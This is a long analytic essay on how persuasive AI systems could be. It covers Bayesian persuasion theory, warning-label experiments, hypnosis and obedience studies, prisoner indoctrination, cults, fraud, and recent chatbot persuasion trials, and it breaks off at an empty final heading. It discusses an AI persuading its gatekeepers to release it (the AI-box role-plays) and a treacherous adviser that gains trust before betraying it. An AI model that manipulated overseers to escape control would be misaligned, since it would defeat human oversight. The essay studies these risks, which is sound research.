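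Some laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, single speakers used noisy evidence and listeners followed it, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted. When two competing speakers took turns in public, they revealed more in total, and the one who went first relied less on noise. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who compete for a listener's business. Each rival discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure becomes complete only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

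The argument holds only if the rivals want different things and have access to the same evidence, and the listener hears all of them. Two consultants paid by the same contractor won't correct each other. Competition also matters much more for some listeners than for others. It halves the judge's conviction rate, but the sceptical listener would act only 0.1% of the time even without it, which is roughly the probability she assigns to the claim.

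### Which mistakes lift the limit

A listener who misjudges the speaker's aim can lose all of this protection. Suppose the judge believes that a neutral laboratory runs the tests and incriminates only one innocent person in ten. After an incriminating result, her estimate of the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%. If the prosecutor has secretly arranged for the laboratory to incriminate everybody, the judge convicts everybody. She updates correctly, but from a false belief about how the evidence was produced. Real listeners often can't check what they hear, and in conversation experiments inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones.

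A listener who instead distrusts an honest speaker will ignore good evidence, so a system known to be extremely persuasive might have trouble convincing people even when it is right.

Hiding evidence is less powerful than it seems if the listener knows there was something to hide. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the speaker withhold results, but not falsify them, doesn't change the outcome as long as the listener knows which tests he ran, because she treats silence as bad news. The adviser who tells a minister only selected truths gets away with it because the minister doesn't know what else the adviser found, or doesn't think about it.

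A listener who counts the same evidence several times is much easier to mislead. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false, so that it should double the odds on the claim. If 17 outlets repeat the report and she treats them as independent, she doubles the odds 17 times. A claim she gave one chance in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999, now has odds of about 131 to 1, so she is more than 99% sure of it because of one weak report. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a stronger result by Levy and colleagues, that a speaker who sends many suitably correlated signals can lead such a listener to essentially any belief he likes, whatever the truth is.

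Not every error in updating has such a large effect. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) discusses listeners who give too little weight to their prior. If the judge gives hers half its proper weight (by taking the square root of the prior odds), the highest possible conviction rate rises from 60% to 76%. The same error raises the sceptical listener's limit only from 0.10% to 0.13%, and ignoring her prior altogether raises it only to about 1.1%. Those figures are for a single message. If she halved the weight on her prior again after every message, five messages with no content would raise her belief from 0.1% to about 45%. A real person seems unlikely to respond that way, which suggests that the rule should not be applied literally to long conversations.

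People can also be wrong about what causes what. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a speaker wants to convince a listener that two things don't affect each other when they do. For example, a manufacturer might want to blame an illness on something other than its product. The speaker can't persuade a sophisticated listener, who knows he can never conclusively prove that there is no effect. He can sometimes persuade a naive one by finding a real flaw elsewhere in her view of the matter and offering a replacement that fits the facts.

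Wrong priors change the limit without removing it. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* analyses the general case. The p/t limit uses the listener's own prior, so it describes how often she would expect to act. If the judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and the true figure is 60%, the prosecutor's test leads her to convict 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7, or 77% of them. The limit on false claims doesn't depend on the true figure. A very sceptical listener is therefore well protected against falsehoods even if her scepticism is misplaced, while one who already leans towards a falsehood is easy to convince of it.

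A speaker facing a sceptic also has some reason to welcome evidence. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, two people with different priors will each expect more information to narrow their disagreement on average, though each expects the other's beliefs to change more. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) identifies conditions under which a listener is better off ignoring how different facts depend on each other, so simplifying does not always make a listener easier to exploit.

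The most important gap, to my mind the one that matters most for questions of control, would be easy to miss in the algebra: 

the listener's wants can change while her beliefs stay the same. Kamenica (2019) treats persuasion purely as providing information and puts changes to preferences through incentives in a separate category. Ordinary persuasion includes changing what people want. If the judge comes to feel that convicting an innocent person is only half as bad as acquitting a guilty one, her threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the prosecutor can get 90% of defendants convicted. If it falls to 30%, he no longer needs any evidence. Similarly, someone who has grown fond of a speaker may do as he asks in order to please him, without believing anything new. The theorem places no limit on how far talk can change people in this way, so only evidence about real people can settle it.

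The listener must also have considered every possibility in advance. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about persuasive AI, one contributor doubts that anybody could list the possible states of the world in most practical cases. A good argument often works by pointing out something the listener had never thought of, and since she had no prior for it, there is no p to put into the formula.

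### Warning real listeners

If people are persuadable partly because they misjudge the speaker's aim, telling them the aim should make them harder to persuade. Researchers tested this with AI chatbots in 2026.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which an earlier study had found relatively large effects. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied what participants saw beforehand. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who saw nothing, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw the label and a notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to conceal that aim, along with the wording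 of the instructions. Their support rose by 6.3 points, which was 6.8 points less than with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

The theory explains fairly well why the label was useless. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The fuller notice gave participants information about the speaker's aim, and those who saw it reported arguing back more in their heads. Because the notice combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

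A general warning may work about as well as a more specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which had not yet been peer reviewed, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, one on housing policy and the other on 15 political questions. Some participants first read a few sentences warning that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in participants' views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). The absolute reductions were modest, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants could see that for themselves once it began. The warnings didn't significantly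 reduce participants' trust in generative AI generally.

The result for shopping is less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers warned participants that a chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored". The persuasion rate fell from about 61% to 55.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A familiar label may not prompt shoppers to consider how the chatbot is steering the conversation.

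These experiments also allow a rough test of the theory's central claim. If listeners correctly anticipated what a persuader would do, their views should not move towards his on average, yet participants in the British study moved 6.3 points even after reading the chatbot's instructions. They may still have been rational, because the scale measured support for a policy, which depends on wants as well as beliefs, and the arguments may have been better than they had reason to expect, particularly since the researchers had picked persuadable issues. The American results are harder to explain this way, because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's initial view, and a rational listener who knew she would hear the other side's best case should have allowed for it beforehand. But some of that movement may be statistical, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a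 milder one the next time.

The size of the warning effects is evidence that people don't normally listen the way the judge does. She already knows what the prosecutor wants, so a few sentences telling her would change nothing, but similar sentences halved the shift in real people's political views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that the accuracy of a disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. A persuader trying to gain control would have a strong reason to write a misleading one.

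## How far words can push one person against their will

Some of the evidence on how far talk can change what people want and do looks alarming, but it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to words. Students have reached for a venomous snake when a hypnotist told them to, and prisoners have come home praising the government that locked them up.

### Four levels of persuasive ability

It helps to separate four things that people might mean by a very persuasive speaker.

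- **Ordinary human.** She persuades about as well as a good car salesman, or a relative who badly wants something.
- **Charismatic leader.** She can give some people an entirely new goal and get them to devote their lives to it.
- **Hypnotic.** She can get people to do some things they would normally never do, either by fitting a great leader's appeal to each listener or by methods that nobody else understands.
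- **Arbitrary control.** She can produce any action a person's body is capable of, whatever that person wants.

An AI system could plausibly become as persuasive as an ordinary person, since that takes no special gift. Most people spend very little time practising persuasion, whereas a language model has been trained on expert writing about nearly everything. The main reason for doubt is that everyday persuasion often depends on more than talk. A car salesman can offer a test drive, and an employer can offer a better job. A man sends his mother flowers partly because she will be hurt if he doesn't, but he can stop talking to a chatbot that nags him. A system that can only send text might therefore be better than a mediocre salesman at winning arguments but worse at selling cars.

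Charismatic leaders have owed much of their influence to circumstances. Rasputin influenced the last Russian tsar and tsarina largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and because the tsarina was foreign-born and isolated. Others at court could see his influence, and some of them murdered him. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an online essay which argues that AI persuasion will be dangerous, concedes that religions struggle to convert adults, because adults already hold competing beliefs. Religions have grown mostly in other ways, such as high birth rates and conquest. The essay responds that an AI system would have advantages over human cult leaders, because people would more readily accept a god that answers prayers, and that it could start with children.

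The argument for the hypnotic level is that people sometimes commit terrible or wildly uncharacteristic acts. Something must lead them to do so, and a system that could study far more data than any human might learn to cause such acts through conversation. Tailoring a leader's message to each listener might also help, though advertisers and religions already tailor theirs to broad groups. If people fall into a hundred or so types in how they respond to persuasion, tailoring the message to the individual adds little. This level would also take much more than a salesman's skill, because a salesman can easily sell a car to someone who came to buy one but can almost never sell one to someone who doesn't want it.

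### Ten words, half a chess set and a cat

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself. The general argument is that intelligence can't make up for too little information and too few possible actions. For example, a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski similarly argued that Stephen Hawking, though vastly more intelligent than a cat, couldn't have got an unwilling one into its carrier.

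These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Chess programs trained to play at a disadvantage have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight, so skill can make up for some missing pieces. Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat, which is roughly what people fear an AI system would do, though that person would still have had to agree.

A speaker with a vocabulary of 20,000 words can form 20,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴³, ten-word strings, most of them nonsense. Even if one of them would work on Caplan, she couldn't find it by trial and error, so she would need to know a great deal about his brain. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections between cells, and speech carries about 40 bits of information a second. If one bit were enough to describe each connection, Caplan would have to talk for about 80,000 years to describe them all.

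An ordinary persuader needs far less information than that. She can learn in half a minute that a man is proud of his daughter, and use that to persuade him. So the shortage of information is a strong objection to the possibility of arbitrary control, but a much weaker objection to the possibility of becoming as persuasive as a great leader over months of conversation.

The best argument that arbitrary control of a person might be possible comes from artificial neural networks. Someone with a copy of an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects its answer, then change many pixels very slightly. A picture of a panda altered this way still looks like a panda to a person, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. Attackers have also found strings of apparent gibberish that make language models comply with requests they normally refuse. If brains have the same weakness, some sentence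 or sound might trigger a particular act. There is a little evidence that they do. In 2018, researchers at Google altered photographs to fool neural networks and found that the changes also misled people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second.

That falls far short of controlling anyone's behaviour. Someone attacking a neural network usually has a copy of it, or of something similar, and can try a million inputs from the same starting state. Nobody has a copy of a particular person's brain, and a failed attempt changes the listener, who may become suspicious or leave. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on brain cells that they had made sensitive to it, but this required direct access to the brain. A seizure is also a breakdown of normal activity, which is probably much easier to cause than making someone walk across a room and pick up an axe.

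The brain may also be chaotic, meaning that small errors in a prediction grow exponentially. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that an error in a model of someone's brain doubles every second, and that the model is useless once the error has grown a millionfold. The model would then work for about 20 seconds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring the brain a million times more precisely would add only another 20 seconds.

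However, chaos mostly affects details. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next January, but she knows January will be colder than July. Similarly, a speaker who can't predict a man's next sentence may still know that an insult will make him angry, and if it doesn't, she can notice and try something else. Chaos makes it very hard to dictate someone's exact movements, but it is much less of an obstacle to changing what he wants over a year.

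### Snakes, acid and electric shocks

Hypnosis would be the obvious evidence that words can make people act against their will. In 1939 the psychologist L. W. Rowland reported that hypnotised people would reach for a rattlesnake and throw acid at an assistant. He also asked 42 unhypnotised people to pick up the snake, and all but one were frightened and stayed away.

In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) tested whether hypnosis was responsible. They recruited six people in Sydney who could enter deep hypnosis and six who couldn't, and told the second six to fool the hypnotist into thinking they were hypnotized. The hypnotist, who didn't know which people were pretending, told all twelve to pick up one of the most venomous snakes in Australia, to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and to throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible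 sheet of glass protected them from the snake, and the experimenters secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid before the throw.

Five of the six hypnotised people tried to do everything they were told to. The sixth became so upset at the sight of a harmless lizard that the experimenters couldn't go on. All six people who were pretending to be hypnotised also tried to do everything.

Orne and Evans then gave the same tasks to people who were neither hypnotised nor pretending to be. When the experimenter behaved as though he expected them to comply, five out of six attempted both acid tasks, though two of those five refused to touch the snake. When he seemed to expect a refusal, three out of six reached for the snake but only one attempted the acid tasks. The experimenters also showed the tasks informally to university colleagues, who all refused even to take out the coin, however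 hard anyone pressed them.

The requests were much the same each time, so the differences must have come mainly from the relationship between the two people and from what the situation implied. Nearly everyone who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe because they believed, correctly, that responsible scientists wouldn't let anybody get hurt. The experiment therefore can't show whether hypnosis could make people do something they believed to be harmful, and Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about it. Groups of six are very small, but even a few unhypnotised people doing the same things are enough to undermine Rowland's evidence.

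Court cases don't establish that hypnosis can force people to do harm. In *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* (1972), Martin Orne reported that every legal case he had found of harmful acts under hypnosis involved a long and intense relationship that could explain the acts by itself. He also retold a story from nineteenth-century Paris in which a hypnotised woman stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with sugar in front of an audience of judges. After the judges left, students suggested to her that she was alone and would undress, and she woke up at once.

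Orne thought that hypnosis might loosen people's inhibitions as a drink or two does, but that group pressure would probably work better. The strongest counterexample to his view is a lawyer who exposed himself under hypnosis in what looked like a public place. Only some hypnotists could get him to do it, which again suggests that his relationship with the hypnotist mattered.

Orne describes Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which did not use hypnosis. A volunteer acting as "teacher" had to give another person a stronger electric shock each time that person failed to answer correctly. The other person, an actor, complained, screamed and finally seemed to pass out. Forty psychiatrists guessed that about one volunteer in a thousand would continue to the strongest shock. Between 30% and 66% did, depending on the version of the experiment.

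Orne thought Milgram's volunteers, like the students in Sydney, took the experimenter's request as a sign that the task was safe. This probably explains some of the obedience. But many of the volunteers sweated and trembled, which they would have had little reason to do if they were confident that the victim was safe.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people carried on because they identified with the scientist and believed the research was worthwhile. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter had a series of set replies. In one, he told the volunteer that the experiment required him to continue, and in the last, the closest to a direct order, he told him that he had no other choice. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, nobody who heard the last reply went on, though it would be expected to work well if people simply obeyed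 orders. The setting also mattered a great deal. Only about a fifth of volunteers went to the end when Milgram's experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, and only a tenth did when two other "teachers" (also actors) refused to continue.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, ordering people to do what they think is wrong works badly, but convincing them that it serves a good cause works rather well. That is still persuasion, and it is dangerous. But Milgram didn't have to persuade anyone that science was worthwhile, because he could rely on a university's prestige. A speaker without such prestige would first have to build it or fake it.

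### Prisoners who changed sides

A prison gives a persuader control over nearly everything around the listener. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors tried to convert American prisoners to communism with lectures, compulsory reading and group discussions. *POW* (1955), a report by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, records that 4,428 Americans came home and 21 chose to stay with their captors, or about one in 200 of those who had the choice. The committee thought few of the 21 were sincere converts. Some were accused of informing on other prisoners, which gave them a good reason not to go home. Most of the 21 later left China.

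The committee worked for the US Defense Department and wanted to reassure the public, so its judgement of sincerity deserves some caution. But the psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners for the army, came to a similar view. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reports that the captors' social control was effective but their indoctrination was not very effective. The captors separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader and put collaborators in charge. They offered tobacco or better food to men who cooperated. Many prisoners signed peace petitions or handed out leaflets, mostly without changing their political beliefs.

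False confessions show the same gap between behaviour and belief. Of 78 Americans whom the captors put under duress, 38 signed confessions to germ warfare. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War found that the captors hadn't used drugs, because withholding food or sleep worked as well. The psychologist Albert Biderman listed isolation, cold, bright lights and lack of sleep among the methods, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman*, and argued that prisoners said whatever would make the torture stop. Someone who needs only a signature may not care whether the signer believes the confession, but this method is coercion and requires a prison and guards.

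Many more prisoners on the other side refused to go home. Over 20,000 of the Chinese and North Koreans in United Nations camps declined to return, including about two thirds of the Chinese. These refusals are poor evidence that the United Nations was better at persuasion. Many of the Chinese had fought for the Nationalists before the Communists absorbed their units, and could go to Taiwan, which the Nationalists still held. Anti-communist prisoners also controlled some of the compounds, where they beat men who wanted to go home or tattooed them with political slogans.

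The most worrying cases are Western civilians whom the Chinese government held for three to five years. On release, some told reporters that they really had been spies and that the government had treated them leniently. Schein and colleagues found no evidence that they had spied, and the prisoners later admitted that their treatment had been far from lenient. Nearly all the American civilians in the study had reportedly confessed to something, but only a small percentage seemed to have become communists. The researchers interviewed just 15 people, chosen because they had experienced the full force of the programme. These cases are good evidence that captors can change some people's deepest beliefs, at least for a while, but not that anybody could do it by talking to people who are free to leave.

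### Recruits and fraud victims

Cults are a better test of that, because recruits can usually walk out. In the 1970s many people accused the Unification Church, whose members were widely known as Moonies, of brainwashing its recruits. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within about two years.

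The workshops produced real converts, some of whom gave up jobs and studies, but they failed with the great majority of people who had been curious enough to come. The figures also exclude everyone who turned down the invitation. A church that wants members and doesn't much mind who they are can manage with this success rate, but it would be of little use to someone who had to convert one particular general.

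Fraud depends even more heavily on selection. Many fraudulent emails tell an absurd story about a fortune stuck in Nigeria, although the trick is notorious and a more plausible story would surely get more replies. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained this in *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the fraudster's time. He loses money on everyone who replies but later sees through him, and an absurd story puts those people off at the start.

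Some made-up figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay him £2,000 each, and answering each reply costs him £20 in time. A plausible email gets replies from 90 of the 100 and from 2% of everyone else, or about 20,000 people. He takes £180,000 but spends about £402,000 answering replies. An absurd email gets replies from only 60 of the 100 and 200 other people. He takes £120,000, spends £5,200 and makes a profit of nearly £115,000.

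The fraudster in this example succeeds with only 0.006% of the people he emails. He succeeds with 23% of those he corresponds with, but this doesn't take a remarkable gift for persuasion, because he never has to persuade anyone who is hard to persuade. His lies still matter, and his victims' losses are real.

If AI cut the cost of each correspondence to a penny, the plausible email would become the better choice for the fraudster, with a profit of almost £180,000, and 90 people would lose their money instead of 60. Losses from fraud could therefore rise a lot without people becoming easier to fool or fraudsters becoming more persuasive, because fraudsters could afford to talk to more people.

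### The AI-box role-plays

People who think a machine could talk its way past anyone often cite a game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. He played an AI system confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep paying attention but could refuse for any reason or none, and could drop out of character. Yudkowsky couldn't offer anything of value outside the game, such as money. Afterwards they announced the result but agreed to keep the conversation secret.

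Yudkowsky won the first two games in 2002, when the gatekeepers stood to lose only small sums. He later played three more for stakes of thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two.

Three wins out of five is surprising, because typing "no" for two hours seems easy. But with so few games, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also volunteers interested in AI, some of whom had said that no machine could persuade them. Such people might be stubborn, or unusually willing to follow an abstract argument to its conclusion.

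The secrecy is a bigger problem, because nobody else can tell what worked. A gatekeeper might have let the AI out because he found an argument within the story convincing. Or he might have decided that losing the game would help warn the public about a real danger, a reason that would be absurd in a real laboratory. He knew throughout that he was talking to Yudkowsky and that nothing would escape.

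On the other hand, Yudkowsky is not a superintelligence, and he had only a few hours. The games are reasonable evidence that some people who feel sure they would never give in are wrong, but poor evidence about guards with real responsibilities, who can end the conversation or call a colleague. Real prisoners have had years to persuade their guards, and few talk their way out.

### Are people gullible?

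The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier also rejects the idea that brainwashing works by wearing these defences down. He thinks people who are too tired or distracted to evaluate a message tend to reject it.

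He adds that many strange beliefs have little effect on behaviour. In 2016 a rumour spread that a child-abuse ring was operating from a pizzeria in Washington, and many people told pollsters they believed it. One man turned up with a rifle, but hardly anybody else did more than leave the restaurant a bad review. People normally do more than that when they think they know where children are being abused.

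The American prisoners in Korea fit Mercier's account well, and so do the people who sat through a Unification Church workshop and went home. The Sydney students fit it better than one might expect, because they had checked who was asking and correctly concluded that they were safe. Fraud victims fit it less well, though Mercier can point out that they are a tiny share of the people fraudsters contact. The civilians who came out of Chinese prisons insisting they were guilty are harder for him to explain.

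On the evidence so far, I think Mercier is mostly right about conversations between strangers who are free to leave. Words played a part in the cases where people did extreme things, but each case also involved trust in an institution, control over the person's surroundings, or a great many others who had refused. This is some comfort about the hypnotic level, but less than it may seem, because a persuader can use words to obtain these other things. A recruiter only has to talk somebody into a weekend in the country, and then into staying for the week, and by then that person is away from all their friends. Orne also pointed out that an unscrupulous person could stage a fake experiment to get people to do real harm. The students' reasoning would have been just as sensible in a fake laboratory, but someone's face would have been disfigured.

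Vigilance also relies on signs that may not work with machines. If a man spends an hour every evening for six months listening to someone's troubles, he probably cares about her, because few people would otherwise give up so much time. A machine can do the same for a million people at once, so its patience is no sign of goodwill. Some users already form intense attachments to chatbots. A long record of good advice doesn't prove goodwill either. Suppose that one adviser in a hundred is treacherous, and that a treacherous adviser gives excellent advice until betrayal would benefit him. After 99 pieces of good advice, a careful listener should be much more confident that her adviser is competent, but she should still think there is a 1% chance that he is treacherous, because both kinds of adviser would have behaved the same way. None of the experiments with snakes, shocks or locked boxes lasted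 long enough to test how people act after receiving good advice for so long.

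## What AI systems achieve in conversation experiments

Experiments with chatbots can show how much of a change came from the conversation, which case histories of hypnotists, captors and recruiters can't, because researchers can alter one thing about the persuader at a time and compare the results. In the large studies of 2025 and 2026, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moved people's agreement with a political statement by around ten points on a 100-point scale. The best AI systems were more persuasive in text than every group of human experts that researchers tested against them. One team checked again five to ten months later and found that most of the effect had gone.

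### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The journal *Science* published the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the model had instructions to argue for one side. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for nine minutes on average.

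Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Among the leading companies' own models, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4o of March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both probably much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. In a direct comparison, the March version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two are about the same size, so the gain presumably came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model once it has learned to predict text. By the estimate above, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less, about 3.2 points.

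They also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the listener most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that two openly available Llama models achieved without it. The smaller of the two went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with the older GPT-4o. The proprietary models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no detectable difference.

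In this early and fairly crude version, the system drafted many replies and tested them on a simulated listener, which added three points at most. The researchers think it would do better if the system could choose between whole strategies as well as wordings.

The instructions also mattered. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists regard well did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them. These techniques may work better for human persuaders.

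Personalisation added only 0.4 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point. This is evidence against the idea that a machine could become hypnotically persuasive by tailoring its message to each listener. But the models had only each person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some conditions, nine facts such as age and party. The experiments didn't test a system with far more information, such as ten years of someone's private messages.

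The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information had an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Models pushed to produce many facts seem to run out of true ones. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it is "not like lies are more compelling than truth".

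The same models moved people about three points more in conversation than with a fixed 200-word message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or personally targeted messages over a generic one, but their study was much smaller and could easily have missed a three-point difference.

### Candidates in real elections

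Views about presidential candidates seem harder to shift than views about policies, at least when voters already know a lot about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the top two candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points.

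One plausible explanation is that Americans had already spent years hearing about Trump, and one more argument should have less effect on people whose views are firm. Even the American effects were larger than those of typical video adverts. However, someone can move towards Harris and still vote for Trump, for example by going from 10 to 14 on a scale that runs from Trump to Harris.

Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results don't depend on hiding that aim. The results may not carry over to a real campaign, where voters aren't paid to listen. The models made more false claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, despite instructions to be truthful. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on both studies, says AI persuades effectively, "although not extraordinarily".

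### AI against debaters and canvassers

Neither study shows whether a skilled human would have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments that compared AI systems with five groups of people, using 18,978 conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026.

Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to rely on facts and evidence.

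The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The selected laypeople came through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions that everyone argued about. The best performers in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

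| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
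| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' effect was about 13 points. (The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI systems in their own experiment, which did slightly better.) Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

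Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their past conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement of one point could easily have been chance. No individual clearly beat the AI average. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

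It seems fair to call this superhuman persuasion if the word means only that AI did better than every kind of person in the study. The AI's effect was roughly 13 points, compared with 8 for champion debaters, which is far short of Bostrom's standard of outdoing everyone else combined. The comparison also leaves out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, and anyone the listener already trusted. The human persuaders had to write each message on the spot, because the software didn't let them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

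### Speed, length and the number of claims

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

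The slower systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well they felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

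This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from volume, but weaker evidence that it comes from the claims in particular. The restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, and thirteen averages can correlate closely without a causal link. Even if claims do matter, they might work in several ways. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or the listener might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

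*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from four companies and found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive. More facts therefore don't help every model on every issue, but the greater volume AI systems produce could still explain why they beat people who type slowly.

### How quickly the effect fades

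In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. The researchers who ran the contest with debaters asked their participants the same questions again in September 2026, and 2,782 people answered, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

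If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, and 39% of it remained after the first month, less than 1% would remain after five. In the longer study, about 15% remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. Any lasting change also makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

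A persuader could try to offset the fading by talking to people again. Suppose, generously, that each monthly conversation added 13 points and that 39% of the accumulated effect survived from one month to the next. The total would settle at about 21 points just after each conversation and about 8 just before the next, because the monthly loss would grow until it matched the monthly gain. But a sixth conversation on the same subject might add much less than the first, or it might stop people forgetting. No experiment has yet tested this properly.

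### Getting people to act

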